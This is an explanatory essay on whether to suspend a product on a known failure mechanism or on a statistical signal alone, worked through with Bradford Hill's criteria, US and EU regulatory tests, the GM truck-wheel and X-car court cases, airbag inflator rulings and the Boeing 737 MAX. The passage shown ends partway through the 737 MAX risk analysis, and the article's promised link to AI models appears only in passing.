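# Suspending a product on a known failure mechanism or on a statistical signal, and what this means for AI models

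## Two kinds of evidence that a product is dangerous

A product suspension is a temporary halt to the sale or use of a product while its maker or a regulator investigates or corrects a danger. Aviation authorities suspend aircraft types, medicines agencies suspend drugs and vaccines, and makers of phones, cars and, recently, artificial intelligence (AI) models have voluntarily suspended theirs. A recall is a campaign to correct or take back products already sold, and unlike a suspension it may leave them in use in the meantime. An interim measure, such as a warning or a new operating procedure, is meant to reduce the risk until a repair is ready, without suspending the product. Reinstatement is the decision to let a suspended product return, and it can rest on quite different evidence from the suspension.

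The people who decide whether to suspend a product usually have to do so while others are being hurt and before anyone knows whether the product is the cause. Suspending it can also cause harm, as when patients go without a medicine, airlines cancel flights or households lose their heating. The evidence tends to be of two kinds. Either investigators can explain how the product fails, or they have only a pattern of harm among its users that nobody can yet explain. AI regulators, who in the EU now have a dedicated law to apply, mostly face unexplained patterns, because the behaviour of many AI models comes from learned numerical weights that people cannot read as a set of rules.

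### What it can mean to know the cause

A failure mechanism is the chain of causes by which a product does harm, understood well enough to predict when the harm will happen again. Prediction is the hard part, because many investigators can explain a past accident in a way that would not help them predict the next one.

Suppose an electric heater occasionally sets fire to a room. Its failure mode, the way it fails as seen from outside, is overheating, whether or not anyone knows the reason. An engineer who opens a burnt heater may find that two contacts in a switch have welded together, so the switch no longer cuts off the current. This is the immediate cause. The root cause is the earliest link in the mechanism that, if corrected, would stop the failure. Here, it is a supplier's change to the alloy in the contacts, since going back to the old alloy would end the fires.

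A maker who says "the cause is known" could mean the failure mode, the welded contacts or the change of alloy, and each supports different decisions. If the maker knows only the failure mode, it can tell owners to watch for scorch marks but cannot say which heaters are at risk. If it knows about the welded contacts, it can inspect heaters and add a fuse as an interim measure. It needs to know about the change of alloy to list the affected batches, limit the halt to them, and make a repair that would justify reinstatement.

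Fire melts metal, so the welded contacts may be a result of the fire and not its cause. A confident but wrong diagnosis could be worse than none, since the maker will then sell the "repaired" heater as safe.

### Counting cases against a background rate

A statistical signal is a pattern of harm among users that suggests the product is causing the harm but doesn't show how. To find one, an analyst needs something to compare the harm with.

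Suppose that 400,000 households each run one of the heaters over a winter, and that similar households without this model have 10 heating fires per million households each winter. This is the background rate, which is how often the same harm occurs without the product. Multiplying it by the number of households using the heater gives the expected count, the number of cases that the background rate alone would produce among users in a given period. Here the expected count is 400,000 × 10 ÷ 1,000,000, or 4 fires, but fire brigades record 12.

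Could that be bad luck? If fires strike independently of one another at the background rate, the number in a winter follows a Poisson distribution (the standard formula for counts of rare events) with a mean of 4, and the chance of 12 or more is

P(X ≥ 12) = 1 − Σ e⁻⁴ 4ᵏ/k!, summed from k = 0 to 11, ≈ 0.0009,

or about one in 1,100. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than one time in twenty. Eight fires would just miss that line, at 5.1%, and nine would clear it comfortably, at 2.1%. It would be odd to let the heating of 400,000 homes depend on the ninth fire.

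The calculation also leaves out most of what can go wrong. An authority that watches 2,000 products with the same expected count should see about two results this extreme every winter by chance alone. Many signals begin with spontaneous reports, which are reports of harm that users, doctors or makers send in, rather than cases found by a systematic search. If only half of the fires reach the authority, the true count is 24. If a newspaper story prompts owners to report fires they would otherwise not have reported, the count rises even though the heaters haven't changed. And if the heater sells mainly to people in old houses with bad wiring, the background rate for those buyers is higher than 10 per million and the expected count of 4 is too low. The wiring could then explain the extra fires, even though the tiny probability makes chance an unlikely explanation.

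### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

So an analyst with a strong signal and no mechanism has ruled out chance but perhaps not much else. People in medicine have long disputed whether that can ever be enough to call the product the cause. Most of the dispute goes back to *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture by the British medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965). Speaking to doctors who dealt with occupational illness, Hill asked when they could conclude that an observed association was causal. He offered nine considerations, none of which he thought indispensable: the strength of the association, its consistency across studies, its specificity, the order of events in time, whether more exposure brings more disease, biological plausibility, coherence with what is already known, experiment, and analogy with earlier cases.

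Of the considerations Hill listed, plausibility comes closest to requiring a mechanism. He thought it helpful, but added that "this is a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because what counts as plausible depends on what biologists know at the time. He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist whose example of absurd reasoning was a ship's passenger blaming his typhus on the vermin on the bodies of the sick, although body lice do spread typhus.

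Hill's best example is the nickel refiners of South Wales, and the calculation is the same as in the heater example. About a thousand workers and pensioners were at risk. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, against one expected from national death rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, against a fraction of one expected. There were 11 deaths from other cancers, against 10 or 11 expected, and 67 from all other causes, against 72 expected. All the excess deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes. A follow-up by the epidemiologist Richard Doll for 1948 to 1956 found 48 deaths from lung cancer, against 10 expected, and 13 from cancer of the nose, against 0.1 expected. Nobody had identified the agent, and no animal experiment had supported the link until shortly before Hill wrote. Hill still doubted that anyone in his audience would hesitate to call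 the evidence proof of a grave hazard.

In 1923, long before anyone suspected a danger, the refinery changed some of its processes, and the men who joined after that year had no nasal cancer and no excess of lung cancer. The danger went away without anybody knowing what had been removed. This fits the question Hill called decisive, whether changing the suspected condition would change how often the harm occurs. It also shows a limit of purely statistical evidence, because a count of deaths could have justified closing the chemical works, but the managers could not have learned from it which change to make.

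Hill's confidence rested on the size of the ratio. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and any hidden factor that could explain this would have to be so closely tied to smoking that researchers should easily find it. For coronary thrombosis the ratio was at most two, and he conceded that diet or lack of exercise might partly explain it. This seems to imply, though Hill did not say so, that knowing the mechanism matters more when the ratio is lower. The invented heater, at three times the expected count, is worryingly close to the lower ratio.

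Hill may have asked for so little biological evidence because little was available. *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century*, a paper on molecular epidemiology, points out that he wrote only 12 years after Watson and Crick proposed the double helix, when researchers poorly understood how exposures lead to disease. Laboratories can now trace far more of those links, so a missing mechanism may count more heavily against a claim than it did in 1965. But researchers often know as little about how a new product could cause harm as they did about nickel.

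The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson gave the best-known statement of the opposing position in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007). They argued that the health sciences base causal claims on evidence of both physical mechanisms (how the cause works) and probabilistic dependencies (whether the cause changes how often the effect occurs). On the usual reading of this "Russo-Williamson thesis", a researcher normally needs both to establish a causal claim. Requiring both is attractive because each kind of evidence covers a weakness in the other. A correlation may come from a hidden common cause, such as the old wiring, and a known mechanism makes that less likely. A mechanism may be real and yet make no overall difference because some other process cancels it. For example, the heater's contacts might weld regularly while a second cut-out prevents every fire.

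The thesis conflicts with evidence-based medicine, the movement that ranks clinical trials and other comparisons between groups above reasoning from biology. Defenders of the thesis reply that it better describes how medical researchers come to accept that something is a cause. Some critics hold that epidemiologists can and should infer causes without knowing what happens inside the body. Others hold that a causal claim needs at least one of the two kinds of evidence, but not always both.

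In perhaps the most useful reply, *Mechanistic evidence*, Illari (2011) found the thesis ambiguous in several ways. "Mechanistic evidence" can mean evidence obtained by a certain method or evidence about a certain thing. The thesis also leaves unclear which mechanism the evidence should concern and how much of it a researcher needs. Illari concluded that two weaker versions of the thesis hold up but stronger ones do not.

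If the thesis requires researchers to identify the agent and trace its path to the tumour, then Hill's case of the nickel refiners is a counterexample. If it requires only some reason to believe that a mechanism exists, the case may well satisfy it, because the cancers occurred in two parts of the airway, in men who worked with the chemicals, and stopped among men hired after the process changed. The weaker reading is more believable, but it is so easy to satisfy that a regulator with a good statistical signal will often do so without having explained the harm.

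Another reply concerns what causation is, and a regulator can probably ignore it. If scientists need both kinds of evidence, theories that define causation only through mechanisms, or only through difference-making, have trouble explaining why. Darby and Williamson's *Imaging technology and the philosophy of causality* reports the philosopher Erik Weber's 2009 answer that at least one purely probabilistic theory, Ronald Giere's, survives this criticism.

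### Proving a cause and having grounds to act

So far this has been about when a causal claim is established, but a regulator can suspend a product without concluding that it causes harm. Hill recognized this in the closing passage of his lecture, "The Case for Action", which most readers seem to skip. Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, complained that researchers overlook what Hill taught about decisions and cite the lecture almost exclusively for its list of "criteria", even though he had said that no set of rules could settle whether a link is causal.

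Hill taught that the evidence needed depends on the action proposed. "Relatively slight evidence" might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness in pregnancy, because the restriction would do little harm if the suspicion were wrong. Fair evidence might justify a factory in replacing an oil that probably causes cancer. Making people give up cigarettes, fatty food or the fuel they like to burn at home would take very strong evidence, though he insisted that even this need not answer every critic. Hill held that the scientific judgment of the evidence should ignore the consequences, and that the standards should differ only in deciding whether to act. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* gives a plainer example, in which an authority may ban a food additive of little importance on weak evidence of harm, without reaching a verdict on causation.

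Hill's idea can be written as a simple formula, though he gave none himself. Let p be the probability that the product is the cause, H the harm that a halt would prevent if it is, and C the harm that the halt would do. Suspension makes sense when p × H is greater than C, which is the same as p being greater than C/H. The heater appears to cause 8 fires a winter beyond the expected 4. If the authority estimates that cold homes and improvised stoves would do as much damage as 2 fires, it should suspend sales once it puts the probability that the heater is responsible above 2/8, or 25%, even though that would be too low for a criminal conviction.

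The weak point is C, which is easy to set too low when we overlook some of the people affected. Hill remarked that "the good lady and the pharmaceutical industry will doubtless survive" the loss of the morning-sickness drug, but a woman who could not keep food down might have considered that loss more serious than he did.

Knowing the mechanism raises p, but it also changes this calculation in ways that have little to do with proof. It lowers C, because a maker who knows about the alloy can halt three batches and leave the other heaters running. It also offers a way to end the suspension. Once the heaters are off, the fires stop whether or not the alloy caused them, and the count that justified the halt can no longer grow. Bringing the product back then requires finding a repair, running an experiment, or reexamining the old cases.

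### Three legal tests

The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out the rule for aircraft in *Airworthiness Directives* (2002). An airworthiness directive is a legally binding order from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that may require inspections, limit operation or prescribe repairs. Under section 39.5, the FAA issues one when it finds that "an unsafe condition exists in the product" and that the condition is "likely to exist or develop" in other products of the same design.

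The rule does not mention a cause, so "unsafe condition" could cover a cracked part even if nobody knows why it cracked. But the rule's second half requires a prediction, so the FAA must have some reason to think that the trouble lies in the design and not in one badly maintained aircraft. A known mechanism is the most direct evidence of this, though the same fault in several aircraft would also count. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, a Corrective Action Review Board is responsible for the finding. For aircraft built abroad, the FAA usually starts from the foreign authority's safety finding, so it may act on a diagnosis that its own engineers did not make.

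In US law, section 2.5 of the eCFR's *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions* (1977) defines an "imminent hazard to the public health" for the whole Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so the definition covers food as well as drugs. An imminent hazard exists when there is enough evidence to show that a product poses a significant threat and creates a situation that "should be corrected immediately to prevent injury" and should not continue during a hearing or other formal proceeding. The Commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is to consider the number of injuries anticipated and their nature, severity and duration.

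This test does not require a mechanism either, but it comes closest to describing one. The Commissioner may declare the hazard "at any point in the chain of events" that may end in harm, and the final injury need not have occurred. If nobody has been hurt yet, there are no victims to count, so the case has to rest on something like a mechanism, such as a known poison in the tablets or a result in animals. If people have been hurt, the wording does not rule out a case built on numbers alone. The FDA proposed to revoke the definition in 1979, dropped the proposal in 1994 and revived it in 1996. The agency eventually kept the text because, as The Tan Sheet's *FDA "imminent hazard" criteria* reported, the term appears in several other provisions and still needed interpreting.

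The European test is the broadest. Article 116 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's medicines code (EU, 2001), requires authorities to "suspend, revoke or vary" a medicine's marketing authorisation once "the view is taken" that the product is harmful, that it lacks therapeutic efficacy, that "the risk-benefit balance is not favourable", or that its composition is not as declared. The first three grounds also apply under Article 117, which covers prohibiting supply and withdrawing the medicine from the market. *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* (Europa Press) reports that most of the EU's new medicines legislation will apply only from December 2028, so Article 116 should remain the test until then.

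Article 116 does not require a mechanism. An authority can find the balance unfavourable by weighing a count of injuries against trial results. It can also suspend a medicine for having the wrong composition, without any injury or theory of injury. Article 116 is the only one of the three tests that names the product's benefit as part of the weighing, which brings it closest to Hill's case for action. The word "shall" makes it less like Hill's case, because an authority that has formed such a view must act, though varying the authorisation, for instance by restricting who may take the medicine, would be enough.

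Much then depends on how readily officials form the view, find the condition or judge the evidence sufficient, and none of the three texts sets a numerical threshold for that. US courts have gone further in motor vehicle cases, accepting that a large enough number of failures can establish a defect before any engineer has explained it.

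## Defective truck wheels and locking brakes: when a count of failures proves a defect

The leading American case began with pickup trucks whose wheels broke. For the 1960 to 1965 model years, General Motors (GM) fitted about 200,000 Chevrolet and GMC trucks with an optional three-piece wheel, about 810,000 wheels in total. In September 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote to the government about an accident in which one of these wheels failed and caused an injury. The agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation and learned that GM already had records of 53 failures.

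The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required vehicle makers to notify owners of any safety-related defect, and since 1974 it has generally required them to repair the defect for free. Neither duty is a suspension. Owners could keep driving their trucks, and GM had stopped offering the wheel in 1965, so there were no sales to halt. The same statute now governs recalls of driving software, such as those by Cruise and Waymo. The case matters here because the government asked the courts to find a defect from a count of failures alone.

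### The broken wheels

GM blamed the owners, many of whom had mounted heavy campers on their trucks. In 1969 it sent 280,000 letters warning about overloading, and later offered to replace the wheels on the 50,000 or so trucks that carried campers or other special bodies. The agency's investigators thought the wheels were at fault. They reported that 96% of the known failures had occurred at loads below the wheel's design strength, and that metallurgical analysis pointed to manufacturing defects, which GM flatly denied.

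Each side had proposed a mechanism for the failures, and neither could convince the other. When the agency ordered GM to notify the remaining owners and GM refused, the government's lawyers argued that a large number of failures was a defect whatever the cause. They filed affidavits (sworn statements) from 160 owners reporting 436 failures. A statistician projected that the government could have obtained 707 affidavits covering 1,503 failures if it had contacted every owner it knew to have reported a failure. In 1974 the trial court accepted the lawyers' argument and granted summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial when the parties do not genuinely dispute the important facts.

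GM appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Leventhal (1975) wrote the decision, *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, which lawyers call "Wheels". Under his rule, vehicles or parts are defective if a significant number of them fail in normal operation, which includes ordinary abuse that a maker can reasonably foresee, such as some overloading or poor maintenance. Failures from age and wear do not count.

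The government must first prove that a significant number of parts failed and that age and wear do not explain the failures. For a part designed to last as long as the vehicle, such as a wheel, a significant number of failures is enough to prove both, and the government does not have to show why the part failed. For a part that owners expect to replace, it must show that a significant number failed before the normal replacement age or mileage.

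The court then presumes that the failures happened in normal operation, and the burden of proof shifts to the maker. GM could still win by proving that the wheels broke because of abuse or neglect that it could not reasonably have foreseen. Otherwise it would lose, even if nobody ever explained the failures.

Leventhal gave no figure for a "significant" number of failures. He said it must be more than trivial, and that a court should look at the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and how much the part matters to safety. It need not be a large share of the parts made. Even the projected 1,503 failures came to fewer than two per thousand wheels, and GM had never denied that a significant number had failed.

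### Why neither side's definition survived

GM accepted that failures alone could prove a defect, but it wanted to count only those on trucks loaded within its specifications. Leventhal replied that Congress was concerned with how vehicles perform when used by ordinary owners, who do not always weigh their cargo or check their tyres. GM's lawyer had told the agency that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion", which made it hard to argue that a wheel needed no margin for overloading.

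The government's definition went too far the other way. The Act protects people against "unreasonable" risk, and Leventhal took this to require common sense about cost. Makers do not have to build tyres that never wear out, or a wheel that holds up under four times its specified load. If the cause of the failures were irrelevant, as the trial court had held, a maker could not raise such points and could only argue that the failures had not happened.

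The resulting rule strongly favoured the government, but it still lost the summary judgment. Its own affidavits showed why a trial was necessary. Depending on the tyres, trucks with these wheels had a maximum loaded weight of 5,500 to 6,700 pounds, but one owner reported a total of 9,700, and more than 100 of the 160 owners had fitted campers. The government's lawyers might have won the case if they had asked owners what their trucks were carrying. They had not asked because they believed the cause was irrelevant, so most of the affidavits contained little or nothing about loads.

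Leventhal thought the government could well win at trial anyway. A plate fixed to every truck gave a maximum rating of 7,500 pounds, and more than 40 of the 160 owners had taken this as their limit. Many dealers had assured buyers that the trucks could carry large campers. GM had also told the agency that a short period of overloading could crack a wheel, which might then break later under a normal load. This weakens the investigators' 96% figure, because the load on the day a wheel broke may not have been the load that cracked it.

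The shifted burden decides who loses when nobody knows the cause. Without it, the government would have had to prove that no broken wheel had ever been on a grossly overloaded truck, which is close to impossible. A maker can also usually investigate its own product better than anyone else can. And the rule does fairly little harm when it gives the wrong result, because the maker has to pay for letters and new wheels but nobody has to give up a truck. C in the earlier formula for acting under uncertainty is therefore low, so a modest probability that the product is to blame is enough. C is usually higher for a suspension, so a regulator cannot simply apply the same rule there.

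In November 1975, nearly seven years after Nader's letter, GM was still under no final order to tell owners that the wheels were defective, and the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1975) also set aside a $100,000 penalty that the trial judge had imposed. The court had made GM send owners an interim notice about the litigation, but such notices may not achieve much. Leventhal cited a Senate report in which 75% of owners responded to recalls when the maker paid for the repair, against 7.6% in one case where GM refused to pay.

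### What makes a defect a safety matter

A maker has these duties only if the defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents or injury. Nobody disputed that the wheels posed such a risk, but GM denied that the pitman arm did, a steering part that could snap on 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. GM argued that the arms broke only at low speed, typically when parking, and its expert estimated a less than 1% chance of even one death among the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road.

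In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), or "Pitman Arms", the majority rejected this in one paragraph. The pitman arms had failed while people were driving, and when one failed, the driver lost control of the car. The majority held that these facts demonstrated an unreasonable risk, without requiring any count of injuries. Judge Leventhal, dissenting in part, would have let GM try to prove that the failures were harmless, though he did not think GM had proved it.

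### The skidding X-cars

The government tried to extend the Wheels rule to GM's X-cars, about 1.1 million front-wheel-drive cars from the 1980 model year sold under names such as Chevrolet Citation and Buick Skylark. Drivers complained that when they braked, the rear wheels locked too early and the back of the car swung round. GM voluntarily recalled about 47,000 cars in 1981 and about 240,000 in 1983 to change brake parts. The government thought these recalls were inadequate and sued in August 1983 to make GM recall all the X-cars.

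By a simple count of reported failures, the government had a stronger case than in Wheels. Twelve drivers with at least 20 years' experience testified in court, and each described more than one such skid. Another 41 gave depositions. An NHTSA engineer reviewed 109 further statements and judged three-quarters of them "consistent with" rear wheels locking. From this, a statistician inferred about 1,400 such cases among the 2,000 or more complaints then on file. By February 1985 the agency was claiming over 4,000.

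The government lost after 113 days of trial. In *United States v. General Motors Corp*, Judge Jackson (1987) held that the government had to show that "failures had occurred, not merely that consumers had complained". A driver who reports a skid cannot tell from the driver's seat how the braking was split between front and rear. Jackson listed many other things that can make a car skid and swing round, including worn tyres, a sloping road, uneven grip and the driver's steering.

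He relied mainly on tests by GM and NHTSA, which between them covered 302 X-cars and 528 competing cars and found that the competitors were more likely to lock their rear wheels first. The tests also measured braking efficiency, which is the deceleration a car can reach before any wheel locks, as a share of what the road surface allows. Among cars that tended to lock their rear wheels first, some competitors scored as low as 60%, but no X-car scored below 70%. Nobody could reproduce the incidents under controlled conditions or find a part that caused them.

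Jackson also accepted GM's accident statistics, which showed that X-cars had no more skidding accidents than other cars and usually fewer. These statistics are weaker evidence than the tests, because a low total can hide a fault that causes only a small share of the accidents. The government objected that a rare brake fault would disappear among the much larger number of accidents caused by driver error. The appeals court called the government's arguments on the statistics substantial but did not decide the point.

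The proposed repair also carried a risk. Shifting more of the braking to the front would make a car less likely to spin but could lengthen its stop. Jackson noted that, on a slippery surface at 30 miles per hour, an X-car needed 84 feet to stop if its front wheels locked and 67 feet if its rear wheels did. He therefore held, as a second ground for his decision, that the government had not shown an unreasonable risk. The appeals court did not rule on this ground, but the example shows that a recall can reduce safety when the diagnosis is wrong.

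### Why a skid differs from a broken wheel

The D.C. Circuit upheld the judgment in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988), and Judge Starr's opinion explains why *Wheels* did not help the government. He wrote that broken wheels and snapped pitman arms were "tell-tale, eloquent manifestations of a defect". But all cars skid in some conditions, and 82.5% of the reported X-car skids had happened on wet, snowy or icy roads. The government therefore had to prove that the skids would not have happened in a car without a defect, and the complaints were not enough to prove this.

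This changed how the burden of proof worked. In Wheels both sides agreed that the parts had failed, so GM had to prove its excuse. The X-car complaints were enough to require an answer from GM, but the government still had to persuade the judge that the cars were at fault. Starr did not require an engineering explanation, and he expressly left open whether complaints alone could establish a defect, but he let the trial judge count the lack of an explanation against the government. So the government doesn't have to identify a mechanism when the failure is clear, but not having one can weaken its case when the failure itself is in doubt.

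In an earlier case, a large number of failure reports had not led to a recall. Starr noted that NHTSA had received over 23,000 reports of Ford transmissions slipping from park into reverse, a far higher rate than in other makes. The agency settled the case instead, partly because it expected serious difficulty proving a defect when the driver's own actions seemed so important.

The government also argued that even if no single driver could judge a skid, an unusually high rate of complaints might show that the X-car was responsible. Starr did not reject this reasoning, but publicity had badly contaminated the complaints. In January 1983, NHTSA had given television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, which an estimated 53 million people saw. The agency had arranged for the test driver to brake on a slippery surface without easing off or steering, and it did not tell the networks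 this. GM and NHTSA received more reports in the two weeks after the broadcast than in the previous three and a half years. Of the sampled complaints that NHTSA had classed as consistent with rear wheels locking, 91% mentioned the publicity.

The X-cars still unchanged after both recalls had drawn only 124 complaints before the film, about one for every 4,900 cars, which was similar to the rate for cars that NHTSA had investigated and cleared. But some of the signal may have been real. GM's figures showed 35 complaints per 100,000 cars for manual X-cars, all of which it eventually recalled, and about 4 per 100,000 for automatics. GM's records also showed the fewest complaints for the cars with the weakest rear braking, which resembles the relation between exposure and disease that Hill looked for. The evidence is not conclusive, because a car magazine had criticised the manual version in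 1979 and may have prompted its owners to complain. The government never made a separate case about the recalled versions, and Jackson found no proof that any version had been defective.

### The expected count and the mark of the product

The difference between the two cases comes down to the expected count. If O is the number of cases observed and E the number that would have occurred without the product's fault, the share of cases due to the fault is

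(O − E) / O.

Sound wheels on properly used trucks hardly ever break, so E is close to zero and the share is close to 1, whether there are 50 failures or 1,500. Gross abuse could still raise E, which is why the court let GM try to prove abuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers of some car report 1,000 skids and an analyst expects 900 without a fault. The fault appears to explain 10% of the skids, but if the true expected count is 1,000, it explains none. An error of about a tenth in E removes the whole effect, and nobody knows E for skids nearly that precisely.

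Counts therefore persuade most easily when the harm is rare without the product. The nasal cancers among Hill's nickel refiners, for example, were stronger evidence than a similar excess of a common disease would have been. Counts also persuade when a physical trace links the injury to the product. Broken wheels meet both conditions, so counting them is more persuasive than counting skids, which usually meet neither.

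A strong enough sign of a defect can make up for not knowing how many products are in use. NHTSA relied on Wheels again in the Federal Register's *Initial Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators* (2026). An inflator is the metal canister that fills an airbag with gas. The Chinese company DTN made these inflators, which were probably imported illegally, and garages had fitted most of them after an earlier crash. Between May 2023 and February 2026, twelve of them burst in crashes and threw metal fragments at the driver, killing ten people and severely injuring two.

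NHTSA could not estimate how many of these inflators were in the United States, so it had no failure rate. It cited Wheels for the rule that it need not identify a root cause, and made a preliminary finding that twelve ruptures were enough to establish a defect. Almost nothing but a defect could explain an airbag killing its driver with shrapnel. Even so, the agency had to identify each inflator before it could count the rupture, and for four ruptures that it learned of between June 2023 and July 2024, it could not at first tell who had made the inflators. A final decision would make it illegal to sell these inflators, which is closer to a suspension than anything the government sought from GM. A mistaken ban would presumably do little harm, because garages can fit other inflators.

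The dispute over air bag inflators made by ARC Automotive shows the limits of using a threshold number of failures to prove a defect. According to Claims Journal's *US Says 52 Million Air Bag Inflators Should Be Recalled* (2023), NHTSA knew of seven ruptures in the United States among the vehicles it wanted recalled, or about one for every 7.4 million inflators. The rate among inflators that have deployed must be much higher, since the ruptures occur on deployment. NHTSA said that the lack of a root cause was no reason for delay, but it also believed that it had found a likely one. ARC replied that the agency had shown no common root cause, that the ruptures were "occasional or isolated", and that tests on inflators from the batches already recalled had found no more defective ones.

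NHTSA (2024) confirmed its initial decision that the inflators were defective. It linked the ruptures to a friction welding process and argued that every inflator made this way was at risk. Several carmakers answered that years of investigation had not established a systemic defect, and some said that none of the millions of inflators in their vehicles had ruptured for the reason NHTSA gave. The agency then backed away from the recall, as Transport Topics reported in *NHTSA Retreats From Massive ARC Air Bag Recall*. The seven ruptures were undisputed, but to extend its finding to 52 million inflators, NHTSA had to show that the others shared the same flaw, which depended on the welding explanation being correct.

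## The Boeing 737 MAX: a known cause after the first crash, a grounding after the second

The ARC dispute was about whether anyone really knew why the inflators had burst. With the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA basically knew the cause soon after the first crash, yet it let the aircraft keep flying until a second one crashed in much the same way.

The MAX is the fourth generation of the Boeing 737, which was first certified in 1967. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, and airlines began flying it that May. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation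 and Infrastructure, is the most detailed account of the months between the crashes. The staff clearly think that Boeing and the FAA both failed, but they quote enough of the documents for a reader to disagree with them.

### How one sensor could push the nose down

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, if its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The MAX had two sensors to measure this angle. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, which changed its handling at high angles of attack. Boeing wanted it to feel like the older models so that airlines could save on retraining, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots call this kind of adjustment "trim".

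MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading after the pilots had retracted the wing flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down even though the plane was flying normally. The pilots could pull back on the control column and trim the nose up again, but MCAS could activate again as long as the false reading lasted. If they didn't reverse enough of the nose-down trim, the stabilizer moved so far that pulling on the column could no longer raise the nose. The pilots of flight 610 countered more than 20 activations before they lost control.

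The crew was the only backup. Boeing and the FAA expected pilots to recognize a "runaway stabilizer", a long-known fault in which the stabilizer moves without a command, and then switch off the electric trim and turn a wheel by hand. FAA guidance allowed four seconds to recognize the fault and react. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds and described the outcome as "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned this test in at least six internal documents, but it told the committee's staff that it could find no record of sharing it with the FAA.

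A real crew would also have had to deal with warnings while handling the trim. The false reading could set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. In a review after the Lion Air crash, Boeing found that its engineers had identified a false reading from one sensor as a possible failure but had left it out of their failure analysis. They had also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one.

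### A directive for pilots

In written answers to the committee, the FAA later said that after the Lion Air crash it knew a faulty sensor had sent wrong data to the flight control computer, which had then trimmed the nose down through MCAS. When it issued an emergency airworthiness directive on November 7, it had already decided that the permanent remedy was to redesign MCAS. The answers appear in the same hearing record as testimony from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (2020).

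The case therefore met the legal test for a directive, which requires an unsafe condition likely to recur in the same design. The directive was an interim measure. It required crews to follow the runaway stabilizer procedure if the stabilizer moved without a command and they saw any of nine other signs. It did not mention MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from a draft because it was not in the pilots' manuals and might confuse pilots in an emergency. The manuals omitted it because Boeing had asked to leave it out in 2016 and the FAA had agreed.

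Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who testified for the Society, called the directive "clearly insufficient". She argued that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, that the long list would not help a crew tell them apart, and that the FAA should have required training. Airlines had been asking about MCAS, which most MAX crews had never heard of, and Boeing described it to them in a message three days after the directive.

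The directive may have looked adequate partly because the FAA and Boeing expected to need it only briefly. On November 27 a Boeing official told the pilots' union at American Airlines that the new software would be ready in "maybe six weeks-ish". Within weeks, the FAA was planning on July 2019.

### The projection of 15 crashes

In late November and December 2018, FAA staff estimated the danger using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which the agency uses to judge whether a fault makes airliners unsafe and how quickly to correct it. They projected that with the directive in force but no redesign, the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing over 2,900 people. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a life of 30 years, and that only 1 crew in 100 would respond wrongly when MCAS activated by mistake.

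This projection assumed that the fleet would never be repaired, which the FAA had no intention of allowing. In December, the relevant risk was the risk up to July, in a fleet that had reached only 387 aircraft by the following March. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure nevertheless describes the decision to keep flying after the projection as a gamble with the public's safety.

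The calculation below is an illustration and not the FAA's own. It treats 15 crashes as the total and spreads them evenly over the fleet's life. It also assumes that the number of crashes is proportional to the share of crews that fail:

expected crashes = aircraft × years × r × f

Here r is the number of false activations per aircraft per year and f is the share of crews that respond wrongly. The FAA's figures give 15 = 4,800 × 30 × r × 0.01, so r is about 0.0104, or one false activation per 96 aircraft-years of service. A fleet of 387 aircraft would have about 2.7 false activations in the eight months from December to July.

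| Share of crews that respond wrongly | Expected crashes in eight months | Chance of at least one crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 0.027 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.27 | 24% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.3 | 74% |

Even a 3% chance of losing an airliner amounts to about five expected deaths. An official who believed the first row could still have argued that a warning to pilots and a quick redesign were a proportionate response, but one who believed the third row could not. The choice between the rows depended on f, and the FAA seems to have had little evidence for its value. The only test that bore directly on f was the Boeing simulator session, which the FAA apparently did not know about.

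The Lion Air crash was some evidence about f. The MAX had been in service for 17 months, and the fleet had grown from nothing to about 240 aircraft, so it had flown for roughly 170 aircraft-years (one aircraft in service for one year). With f at 1 crew in 100, the expected number of MCAS crashes in that time was 0.018. Either the crash was bad luck with odds of about 1 in 56, or false activations were more common or crews worse at handling them than the FAA assumed. The FAA could fairly reply that those crews had flown without the directive and later ones would do better, but then the 1 in 100 was a forecast of how well the directive would work.

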